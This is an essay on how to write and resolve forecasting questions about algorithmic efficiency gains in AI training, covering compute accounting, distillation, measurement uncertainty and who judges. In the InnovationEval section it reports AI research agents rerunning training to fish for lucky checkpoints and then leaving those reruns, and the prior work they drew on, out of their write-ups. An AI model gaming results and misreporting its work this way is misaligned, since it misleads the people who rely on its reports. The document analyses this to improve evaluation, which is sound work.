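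Graders are harder to classify, because on-policy distillation is a form of grading. GLM-5's developers also used models as judges in reinforcement learning, and many of these judges gave only a right-or-wrong verdict on a whole answer. A judge that compares an answer with a known solution does roughly what a checking program would do, while one that picks the better of two essays passes on more of its own preferences. One workable rule is to treat scores on individual tokens as distillation and a single score per answer as reinforcement learning, and to count the compute needed to run the judge in both cases. Question writers worried about judges that took a lot of compute to train could count that compute too.

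Web pages now contain so much AI writing that almost any new model learns something from older ones. Developers can filter some of it out, as GLM-5's did for mathematics and science, but no filter is perfect. Nobody can list all the models whose output is on the web, or add up their training compute. The practical solution is to use the same web pages to train models with the old and new methods, so that both learn from the same AI writing. The criteria can then count as "distillation" only training on model output that a developer deliberately collected or generated for that purpose.

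## Excluding changes in compute

A resolver who adds a teacher's compute to its student's total is already counting compute from outside the final training run. How much more to count depends on whether "total compute held fixed" refers to the compute of one training run or to all the compute that a company or the whole world has.

Forecasters who worry that a small group will train a dangerous model, and governments that want to monitor large runs, need to know how much compute a single training run uses. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on tracking compute, because developers outside the monitored clusters may soon have enough compute to train such models. A reply points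 out that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

Forecasts of AI that accelerates its own research need to exclude changes in the world's total compute. Forethought describes a software-only intelligence explosion as one in which better algorithms alone lead to a rapid takeoff while that total stays constant.

Suppose a company can perform 10^26 FLOP in one year and 3 × 10^26 in the next. Its best model in the first year takes 10^25 FLOP to train. In the second year it uses 10^26 FLOP on experiments, finds a new method and matches the old model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much. The experiments alone would have used all of the first year's compute, so the company might not have found the method without the extra chips.

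A question with the wider meaning should also say whose compute stays fixed, since a company can rent more chips without changing the world's total. The resolver would then need to know how the company used its chips, which few companies reveal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a breakdown of this use.

### What to count in one run

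The usual formula for the compute used in a single training run is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to predict the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* puts the model's pretraining at about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much.

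The formula can also undercount operations. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens, produced a 30-layer model that runs ten of its layers five times for every token. Each token therefore passes through 70 layers, and a count based on the number of parameters misses more than half of the operations. A question should specify a count of the operations each token requires.

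Reinforcement learning compute needs a separate calculation because the model first generates practice answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on some or all of them, at about six more. Leaving this stage out can greatly change the measured gain. Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 10^23 for reinforcement learning, and a new model that matches it took 10^24 and 4 × 10^24. The gain is 10x if the criteria count only pretraining and 2x if they count both stages. According to backslashN, it was unclear whether Anthropic's 10^26 figure included reinforcement learning until a follow-up post on social media established that it did.

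The table gives one workable set of rules for each meaning of "total compute".

| Use of compute | Fixed compute for one run | Fixed compute for a whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning, including writing the practice answers | Count | Count |
| Writing synthetic data for the model | Count | Count |
| Failed training runs | Leave out for both models | Count |
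| Small experiments and searches for better methods | Leave out for both models | Count |
| Answering users | Leave out, but limit the compute per answer | Count |

The words "for both models" matter because developers say little about their failures. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, which builds coding models, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code with 48 times fewer FLOP. Magic's early attempts at larger runs "kept blowing up", and it attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model design, optimizer, training objective and data. The 48x figure compares final runs and leaves out the compute used for that work, which is fair if it also leaves out any compute DeepSeek used for failures and experiments. A resolver who added research compute only for Magic would be comparing a whole project with a single run.

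(Magic's figure would still not settle a strict question about algorithms, because it includes the gain from better data.)

### Pfau's question about fine-tuning

In Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models*, the AI researcher Jacob Pfau asked whether any language model would use more FLOP for fine-tuning than for pretraining before 2026. The model had to come from after 2022 and beat the best perplexity of a year earlier on the Pile or similar text. (The criteria literally require a perplexity "above" the old record, although lower is better.)

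Pfau classified training by its method and when it happens. All reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning. So does training on synthetic data or extra supervised examples, if developers deliberately add it after training on a generic dataset. Training on text and images together counts as pretraining by default. If all the leading models began to mix reinforcement learning or instruction training into the first stage of training, Pfau would probably declare the question ambiguous.

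Under these rules, a trillion tokens of synthetic text could count as pretraining if the developer mixed them with web pages, or as fine-tuning if the developer used them afterwards, even though the compute would be the same. A question about algorithmic gains can avoid this problem by counting the total compute for all stages, from random initialization to the finished model.

The criteria also don't make clear whether "fine-tuning" includes writing practice answers. For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters might pretrain on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, it might then write 15 trillion tokens of answers (1.5 × 10^24 FLOP) and train on 6 trillion of them (1.8 × 10^24 FLOP). If fine-tuning includes writing the answers, it takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than pretraining, and the question resolves yes. If it includes only adjusting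 the parameters, the question resolves no.

A lack of figures turned out to be the bigger problem. In 2024 a commenter on Manifold estimated that Llama 3.1 had used about 100 billion tokens after pretraining, less than 1% of the roughly 15 trillion used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then grew quickly. A figure xAI published for its Grok 4 model suggested that the later training had overtaken pretraining, but someone called this pretty weak evidence in another comment. While the question was still due to close in early January, traders on Manifold put the chance of a yes at 42%.

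Under Pfau's rules, if the answer was unclear at the deadline, the question would stay open for another year. If it was still plausibly unclear after that, it would resolve as N/A, which cancels the trades. In January 2026 Pfau reopened the question until the end of the year and offered to settle it sooner if anyone produced FLOP figures from a 2025 run. The market later stood at 37%.

The extra year gives evidence time to emerge without giving developers more time to reach the milestone, but it only helps if somebody publishes the figures. Forecasters also have to consider the chance of an N/A, because the price reflects the chance of a yes assuming the question doesn't resolve N/A.

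### FLOP, chip-hours, days and dollars

Developers often report the cost of training in chip-hours, days or dollars instead of FLOP. These units also register changes in hardware and prices.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each costs about $14 million. The table shows how many times smaller each figure for the run becomes after various changes.

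| Change | FLOP | Chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% | 1x | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.25x |
| Lower-precision arithmetic runs twice as fast | 1x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| New chips are four times as fast and cost twice as much to rent | 1x | 4x | 4x | 2x |
| All rents halve | 1x | 1x | 1x | 2x |
| All four changes together | 1x | 10x | 10x | 10x |
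| A new method needs a tenth of the operations | 10x | 10x | 10x | 10x |

The last two rows differ only in the FLOP column. A question about "ten times cheaper training" would resolve yes in both cases, although the model in the fifth row learns exactly as much from each operation as before. Conversely, a method that halves the number of operations but uses the chips half as well gives a 2x gain in FLOP and none in chip-hours.

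Better utilisation alone can't produce a tenfold gain, because a developer who starts at 40% can improve by at most 2.5x. Large developers haven't come close to that limit. Google trained PaLM at 46% utilisation in 2022, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 at 38–43% in 2024. Lower precision and newer chips leave more room to mistake compute gains for algorithmic ones.

Algorithmic and engineering improvements are hard to separate, even for people who know every change. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time each recent improvement saved. Those it classes as machine learning total about 19 seconds, and those it classes as engineering total about 9. But the machine-learning list includes greater use of a lower-precision number format, which in the table above would save time but no FLOP.

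Many innovations that researchers call algorithmic don't reduce FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of these, 13 perform mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently, for example by dividing the work better among thousands of chips. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives the same FLOP count with or without them.

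FLOP is therefore the right unit for a question about how much a method learns from a given amount of computation. For a question about AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, chip-hours on a named chip are better, because AI systems can get more from the same hardware by writing faster chip code. Dollars suit neither question because they also depend on chip rents. Magic reports that matching V4 Pro cost about $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and this figure would fall with rents even if Magic never improved its method.

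### A small model trained for longer

A small model can take more compute to train than its size suggests. By the rule published with Chinchilla, a model with 8 billion parameters makes the best use of its training compute with about 200 billion tokens. *LLM Training Demystified* (2026) notes that Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many. The training run therefore took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^22. The extra training gave Meta a better model that still takes little compute to run. Somebody who compared only parameter counts would credit the improvement to a more efficient method.

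Small models trained this way also make poor baselines. Chinchilla's fitted loss curve predicts that a model with 60 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would use 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and reach about the same loss as this Llama. That is a 1.7x gain in training efficiency without any new idea. But the larger model would need 7.5 times as much compute to generate each token, which a comparison of training runs leaves out.

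### More computation for each answer

Reasoning models can improve their answers by writing more before answering. A new model can therefore match an old one with less training compute by using more compute when it answers.

Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP to train and writes answers of 1,000 tokens. A new model took 10^24 FLOP but needs 30,000 tokens per answer to match the old one. If both have 100 billion active parameters, the old model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP per answer and the new one uses 6 × 10^15. The developer saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training, but the longer answers use up that saving after about 1.6 billion questions, which a popular chatbot can receive within days.

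The new model may still raise concerns about misuse, since a small group might need only a few thousand answers. The lower training cost would matter much more to that group than the cost of each answer. But it would be wrong for a question to treat the whole 10x as the result of a better training algorithm.

The criteria could require both models to use the same compute per answer or stay under the same limit. They shouldn't rely only on each model's best performance. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, explains that some models now keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever used in training, so their best performance depends on how much compute the tester is willing to use.

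### Data saved by spending compute

In March 2026, the organisers of the Slowrun reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. They trained ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, on the same 100 million tokens and combined their predictions. The combined models performed as well as a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

This took about 44 hours on 16 H100 chips, according to the records of *NanoGPT Slowrun*. The standard model needs about 30 seconds on eight such chips to process 100 million tokens once, so it would process a billion in about five minutes. The ten models therefore used roughly a thousand times as much chip time to reduce the text needed by nine-tenths. A standard model has to be larger to make good use of a billion tokens, so the true ratio is smaller, but the method probably still uses over a hundred times as much training compute.

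Each prediction also takes about 23 times as much compute as one ordinary pass through a single 1.8-billion-parameter model, because all ten models process every token and each repeats ten of its layers.

The Slowrun builds on *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that combining many models could match its baseline with 5.17 times less data. The estimate assumes that both the size and the number of models grow without limit. Nobody can do this in practice, so the 5.17x figure doesn't show how much compute a developer would save. Kim and colleagues also distilled eight models into one the size of a single member, which kept 83% of the benefit. Distillation could remove most of the extra compute needed per answer, but the developer would still have to train all eight models first.

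A better algorithm can reduce the compute that such methods need. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) builds its ensemble from snapshots of a model saved at different points in training, so the developer doesn't have to train every member from scratch. Eight snapshots needed about 67 passes through the data to match eight separately trained models, which needed 256 in total.

That is a 3.8x reduction in passes, but each pass takes more compute. The new method repeats the ten middle layers from the start, while the separate models do so only in the second half of training. It also uses the previous snapshot as a teacher for most of the run. By a rough count of the layers, each pass takes about 1.75 times as much compute, which leaves a gain of about 2.2x. Measuring in passes through the data is therefore another way a gain can be overstated.

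A question about compute efficiency should resolve no for the Slowrun's method, even if the method is valuable when text is scarce. A question about data efficiency should state how much compute a method may use.

### The compute behind a discovery

Finding a better algorithm takes compute too. For each of the 36 innovations in the catalogue, Barnett estimated the FLOP used in the experiments reported in the original paper and the capacity of the hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The entry that used the most compute, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP.

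The whole catalogue totals about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Barnett calculates that about half the innovations would have needed no more compute than GPT-2's training, and that about half could have come from a developer with only eight H100s. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These figures probably understate the compute that discovery took. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and many of the later tests at larger scale. The catalogue also covers only innovations that reached two families of open models, so it misses those that other companies keep secret. On the other hand, the figures may exceed the minimum that each discovery required, because researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

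The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If that continued, the median innovation would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

More compute can make an idea easier to notice as well as easier to test. Forethought argues that when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, larger experiments make that advantage easier to see. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so a researcher would need less skill to notice the improvement. A company that discovers more good algorithms after buying more chips may therefore have found some of them because of the extra chips, even if each algorithm later saves compute for everyone.

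Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to test thousands of variations and finds a method that cuts a training run from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24. Each run saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company recovers the compute it used in the search with its twelfth run. Another developer who reads about the method gets the full tenfold reduction on its first run.

This gain should count in full for a question about one training run. The search used a huge amount of compute, but nobody has to repeat it. The same gain is weaker evidence for a forecast about research on a fixed stock of chips, because the search has to share those chips with the company's other work.

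This reasoning assumes that what the search finds also works for other developers. Prime Intellect had AI agents do about 10,000 runs to speed up the training of one small model. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. Settings tuned so closely to one model may not suit another, and Magic found that many changes help tiny models but not big ones.

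A resolver can check whether the search compute belongs in the training total by asking for a second model of a different size, trained with the published method and no new search. If the saving appears again, the search was part of discovering the method and its compute can be left out. If every new model needs its own search, that compute should be included.

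## What evidence settles the question and who decides

To test whether a saving repeats in a second model, someone has to train that model. Usually nobody has done so by the deadline, so the resolver must rely on what the developer and outsiders have published. The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how well they show what caused a gain.

| Evidence | Better data | Distillation | Added compute |
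|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Excludes it if both methods train on the same text | Excludes it, since the replicators know whether they used a teacher | Measures it, at whatever scale the replicators can afford |
| Developer's published ablation | Excludes it if both methods train on the same text | Depends on the developer's account of its teachers | Measures it in the test runs, not the final run |
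| Developer's statement | Describes the data, but outsiders can't check | Describes the teachers, but outsiders can't check | Gives a figure from the training logs, which outsiders can't check |
| Outside estimate of compute | No information | No information | Gives a rough figure for the final run |

Independent replication is possible on a small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from different years and attributed a 12.0x gain to data and a 3.7x gain to models. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP run.

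Developers can run larger tests. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes a "scaling ladder" of models of increasing size. The team measures a candidate design's compute-equivalent gain at several sizes because the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows.

Microsoft AI publishes the efficiency gain in both FLOP and training time. Its chosen design alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones. A version with experts in every layer was 0.94 times as efficient in FLOP and 0.73 times as efficient in training time, which makes the chosen design 1.06 times as efficient in FLOP and 1.37 times in training time. A resolver can use figures like these directly, though the developer decides which experiments to publish.

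### What uncertainty does to a threshold

Most resolvers will have two compute figures, at least one of them an estimate. Suppose each is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that about two times in three the true figure lies between half and double the estimate. If the errors are independent and log-normal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), the error in the gain is

√(0.301² + 0.301²) = 0.426

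where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. An error of 0.426 on this scale is a factor of about 2.7.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a measured gain of 12x is only 0.079, or 0.19 standard deviations, above 10x. If the resolver had no reason beforehand to expect a large or small gain, the probability that the true gain exceeds 10x is about 57%. For 95% confidence, the measured gain has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, or about 50x.

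| Error in each compute estimate | Chance that a measured 12x is really above 10x | Chance that a measured 20x is | Measured gain needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 76% | Over 99% | 15x |
| Factor of 1.5 | 62% | 89% | 26x |
| Factor of 2 | 57% | 76% | 50x |
| Factor of 3 | 55% | 67% | 130x |

These figures cover compute only. Any doubt about whether the two models perform equally well widens the error further.

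Question writers have to choose between wrongly accepting small gains and wrongly rejecting large ones. With errors of a factor of 2, a rule that accepts any measured gain above 10x would wrongly pass a true gain of 5x about 24% of the time. A rule that requires 95% confidence that the gain exceeds 10x would reject a true gain of 20x more than 80% of the time. The resolver could instead settle the question at a probability, such as 57%, and score forecasters against that, but everyone would have to agree on the size of the errors before the question opens.

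The 57% also falls if large gains are rare. Suppose that before seeing any figures, a resolver expected a gain of about 3x, give or take the same factor of 2.7. After a measurement of 12x, the best estimate is 6x, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and the chance that the true gain is at least tenfold is 23%.

The number of models people check also matters. If ten new models each have a true gain of 5x over a different baseline, and each has a 24% chance of measuring above 10x, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If any model can satisfy the criteria, the resolver will probably be looking at the one with the largest upward measurement error.

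Errors in the two compute estimates sometimes cancel. If one analyst estimates both from chips, training time and an assumed utilisation that is 30% too high for both models, the ratio is still correct. A resolver should therefore take both figures from the same source where possible. An exact count published by the baseline's developer helps even more, because with only one uncertain figure, the gain needed for 95% confidence drops from 50x to 31x.

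### A question that accepts estimates

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's live question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) covers whether anyone will train a model using at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, with separate forecasts for American and other developers.

A developer's direct statement takes precedence over any estimate. If there is no such statement, the resolver uses Epoch AI's database. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, RAND's team will consult experts or other research organisations. Epoch AI labels its estimates from "Confident" to "Speculative", but the criteria state that these labels don't affect how the question resolves.

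This makes the question easy to settle. It also means that a speculative estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 resolves it yes, even though an error of a factor of 2 would put the chance that the model really passed the threshold at about 55%. An estimate of 9 × 10^26 would not resolve it yes, although the chance would still be 44%. That may be acceptable for a question about the size of training runs. A question about algorithmic gains needs two such estimates and a performance comparison, and a compute database has no information about what caused a difference in performance.

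The order of precedence also needs more care when the question is about efficiency, because a developer that wants credit for a better method has a reason to report a low figure for its new model. It would be safer to accept a developer's figure only if the developer names the model, lists the stages the figure covers and gives enough detail for others to check the arithmetic.

Microsoft AI has published enough detail about MAI-Thinking-1 for anyone to calculate the compute used before reinforcement learning. The base model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

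### Statements from inside companies

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on social media that better algorithms accounted for a large part of recent gains in AI capability, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports the post and adds that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each model uses or how much each contributes.

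Someone in McCandlish's position can see the internal experiments, so the statement is evidence that algorithms matter. But it can't settle a question with a threshold, because it gives no multiple or baseline and doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of better data.

The limit of 10^26 FLOP in the same disclosure is more specific, but it applies only to "most" of the year's Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are exceptions, so a resolver can't apply the limit to any one model. If McCandlish had named a model, even an upper limit would be useful, because it would give a minimum for the gain over a known baseline.

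Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If "most" includes them, that guess was at least three times too high. Nesov now suspects several assumptions were wrong, including the number format Anthropic trained in, how fully it used its chips, and how much text it used per parameter. Estimates for models whose developers disclose little may be off by more than a factor of 2.

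McCandlish may also have had an interest in a low figure, since California's SB 53 applies to models trained on more than 10^26 operations. But 自由時報 reports that in June Anthropic recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to a tenth of its current level, which a company trying to stay below the limit would be unlikely to do.

Statements about distillation need equally close reading. Microsoft AI writes that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". It used no model-written text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected. This exclusion is unusually clear, and it rules out the most worrying case, in which a student model gets its abilities from another company's expensive model.

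The phrase about third-party models doesn't rule out other teachers. Microsoft AI used self-distillation during reinforcement learning. It also trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in a single model. That model would qualify under a rule against outside teachers, but it might not under Johnson's wording, which bars any "distill". The phrase about third-party models also doesn't settle whether a model that filters documents or grades answers counts as a teacher.

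If a developer says nothing about distillation, the resolver can't assume there was none. Nobody in the argument over the GPT-4 bet could settle whether DeepSeek had distilled V3 from another model. The company that owns the suspected teacher may have records of unusually heavy use, but these would show only that somebody collected the teacher's answers, not how much the answers helped. The company making the accusation is also often a competitor of the developer.

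The criteria can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to list every model whose output it deliberately used in training. A developer that refuses doesn't qualify. This would exclude some honest companies that keep their methods secret, but otherwise the resolver would have to guess what they did.

Partial checks by outsiders are also easy to misread. Magic claimed a 48-fold gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro and asked Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, to verify the scores of the models it used as baselines. That check covers the baselines' performance, but not Magic's own compute or training data. The gain also varied with the baseline and the test. On mathematical reasoning, it was 127x over DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15x over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some of the test text is private code, so outsiders can't repeat the whole measurement.

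People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about its cause. OpenAI's published losses show a sharp acceleration from early 2026, and Cotra and Denain discuss what might explain it and what further data would help. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that they left out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on unused compute.

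On this account, part of the jump comes from added compute and the rest from ideas that people had worked out gradually. gw treats it as the explanation others have to beat, without insisting that it is right. Readers can't tell which explanation is correct from a curve of loss against release date, because it doesn't show how much compute or what data went into each model. Davidson has asked companies to publish their gains at constant compute, which would help.

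An auditor with access to a company's files can check evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to Lorica, and drew on internal performance data, training compute, staffing records and interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the evidence behind the conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

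Auditors and companies can also interpret the same material differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Question writers who rely on an audit should specify whether a finding of "plausible" is enough for a yes.

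### A controlled test and its write-ups

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI systems can invent new training methods. It is a useful example for resolvers because the organisers controlled the conditions and compared the results with the systems' own descriptions of them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment with two AI agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method as a baseline, and had to develop a new post-training method that scored better, without internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

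Fixing the baseline and the research budget makes it hard to succeed by adding chips, and cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up the answer. Epoch AI also compared scores at similar elapsed training times. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

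The 15% is a share of SDPO's improvement in score, so it can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without a scaling curve. It also comes from one task with one human paper as the comparison. (A blanket bar on distillation would exclude SDPO itself, whose full name is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, although its teacher is the model being trained.)

The write-ups gave a better impression than the experiments justified. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups described the agents' mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on.

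Reporting only the best of several runs can make a worthless method look useful. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten averages about 1.5 points above the method's true score. A resolver should compare averages over a number of runs fixed in advance and require the developer to report every run.

Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra got the highest score partly by rebuilding SDPO, which its training data had probably included. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO. The saving in such a case could be real even though the idea is old, so if a question is about a new algorithm, someone has to search the earlier literature as well as rerun the code.

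Human researchers also have reasons to oversell their results, so all of these checks should apply to their work too. But as agents write more research reports, a resolver will need to look at logs and code more often, because a detailed, confident description of a mechanism is weak evidence that the mechanism produced the gain.

### A person, a database or a panel

Somebody has to apply the criteria. Johnson's bet left this to an arbiter, and Pfau judges the question about fine-tuning personally. A named person can quickly settle cases that nobody foresaw. But forecasters then have to predict that person's judgment, and the person may lose interest or be trading on the question.

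A fixed data source, such as Epoch AI's database, is more predictable, but any mistakes in it that affect the question carry over into the official answer, and it may not record the data needed to answer the question. It works best for a single quantity, so it suits RAND's question better than one with three exclusions.

Experts can weigh evidence about data, teacher models and compute together. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors grade the results. These judges knew the problems in detail, but the people who know most about a commercial algorithm usually work for its developer.

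A larger panel helps if its members make independent mistakes. If seven experts are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 87% of the time. But if all seven rely on the same misleading company statement, they may all be wrong. METR's panel is hypothetical, which avoids arguments about who should sit on it but means it can't produce a verdict.

Some surveys ask people to forecast what a panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality.

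The institute's report originally presented the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match it. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this was wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

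0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

so an honest forecaster would answer 36%, not 23%.

Forecasters in the survey predicted a share of the panel rather than that probability, and the best answer depends on how the organisers score it. If a forecaster expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" in a fast world and 13 in a slow one, an answer of about 21 people, or 37%, minimises the average squared error. Under absolute error, the best answer is 13 people, or 23%. LEAP used squared error, but few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions alone ran to several pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

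The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that a panel's answer can be scored, while people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, and pointed out that the report's main findings didn't rest on this one question. These are fair points, but we still can't tell from the answers how many respondents understood what they were forecasting.

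titotal suggests asking separately how likely rapid progress is, and what the panel will say. The same approach would work for algorithmic gains. Forecasters could give the chance of a tenfold gain after all exclusions, then the chance that a named panel will find that one occurred. The panel should vote on the threshold directly. If its options are "mainly algorithms", "mainly data" and "mainly compute", it could choose algorithms for a model whose method contributed only a threefold gain.

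### Deadlines, late evidence and voiding

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises question writers to name the document that would prove the event and to put the deadline in the question. It also warns against paraphrasing a market's fine print, because a summary can omit the rule that decides a close case. FutureSearch sells forecasting software, but the advice applies equally to human resolvers.

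A question about an algorithmic gain usually needs two deadlines, one for the model's public release and a later one for the evidence. For example, a developer may release a model in May, publish its compute figures in September and allow a replication the next spring.

To qualify under RAND's question, a model must be published by 31 May 2027, but the evidence can come later. If the developer doesn't disclose the model's compute, the administrators will wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If the model qualifies, they resolve the question as of its publication date and don't score forecasts made after that date, so nobody earns points for predicting something that has already happened. The rule sets no limit on the wait, but a question that depends on replication probably needs one, perhaps a year.

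RAND will void its question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest known model at the time, Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that estimate were uncertain by a factor of 2, there would be about a 16% chance that Grok 4 had already passed the threshold. A question about algorithmic gains needs a similar rule in case somebody discovers that an older method had already achieved the saving.

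Voiding is fairly common even for ordinary questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues put the historical rate on the forecasting platform Metaculus at about 8% in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They estimate a rate of about 4% (95% interval 1% to 8%) for 1,499 questions that their AI system wrote, mostly about politics, economics and current affairs.

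In the sample of 100 that a human expert checked, three questions should have been void, all for lack of data. A government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting figures. For the other two, the sources named in the criteria didn't publish the data needed. The rate could easily be higher for questions about training compute, which companies have reasons to keep secret.

Bosse and colleagues also tested AI agents as resolvers and found an error rate of about 5%. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A person took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully, and separating an algorithmic gain from a data gain would take far longer. If an AI agent resolves such a question, the criteria should specify when to void it.

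A sensible rule is to void a question when its test has become impossible, for instance because the baseline was misidentified or nobody can run the chosen benchmark any more, but not when the evidence is merely weak or conflicting. If the resolver voids every question where a developer keeps its compute secret, the remaining questions will mostly concern developers that disclose theirs, and their results will be weak evidence about the others.

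### When silence counts as "no"

Many questions avoid this by resolving no unless someone proves the event by the deadline. That is simple, and it prevents a company from winning with an unsupported announcement. But it changes what people are forecasting:

P(yes) = P(gain) × P(proof in time, if there is a gain) + P(no gain) × P(false proof, if there is none)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some developer achieves a tenfold algorithmic gain. If one does, the chance of adequate public proof before the deadline is 30%. If nobody does, there is a 2% chance that the resolver accepts a mistaken claim. The correct forecast that the question resolves yes is 6% + 1.6%, or 7.6%. Someone who read this as the chance of the gain would underestimate that chance by more than half.

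The forecast can also change without any change in algorithms. If a new law made developers disclose their training methods, and this raised the chance of proof from 30% to 60%, the correct forecast would rise from 7.6% to 13.6%. If the leading companies became more secretive, the forecast would fall, perhaps just as they were making their largest gains.

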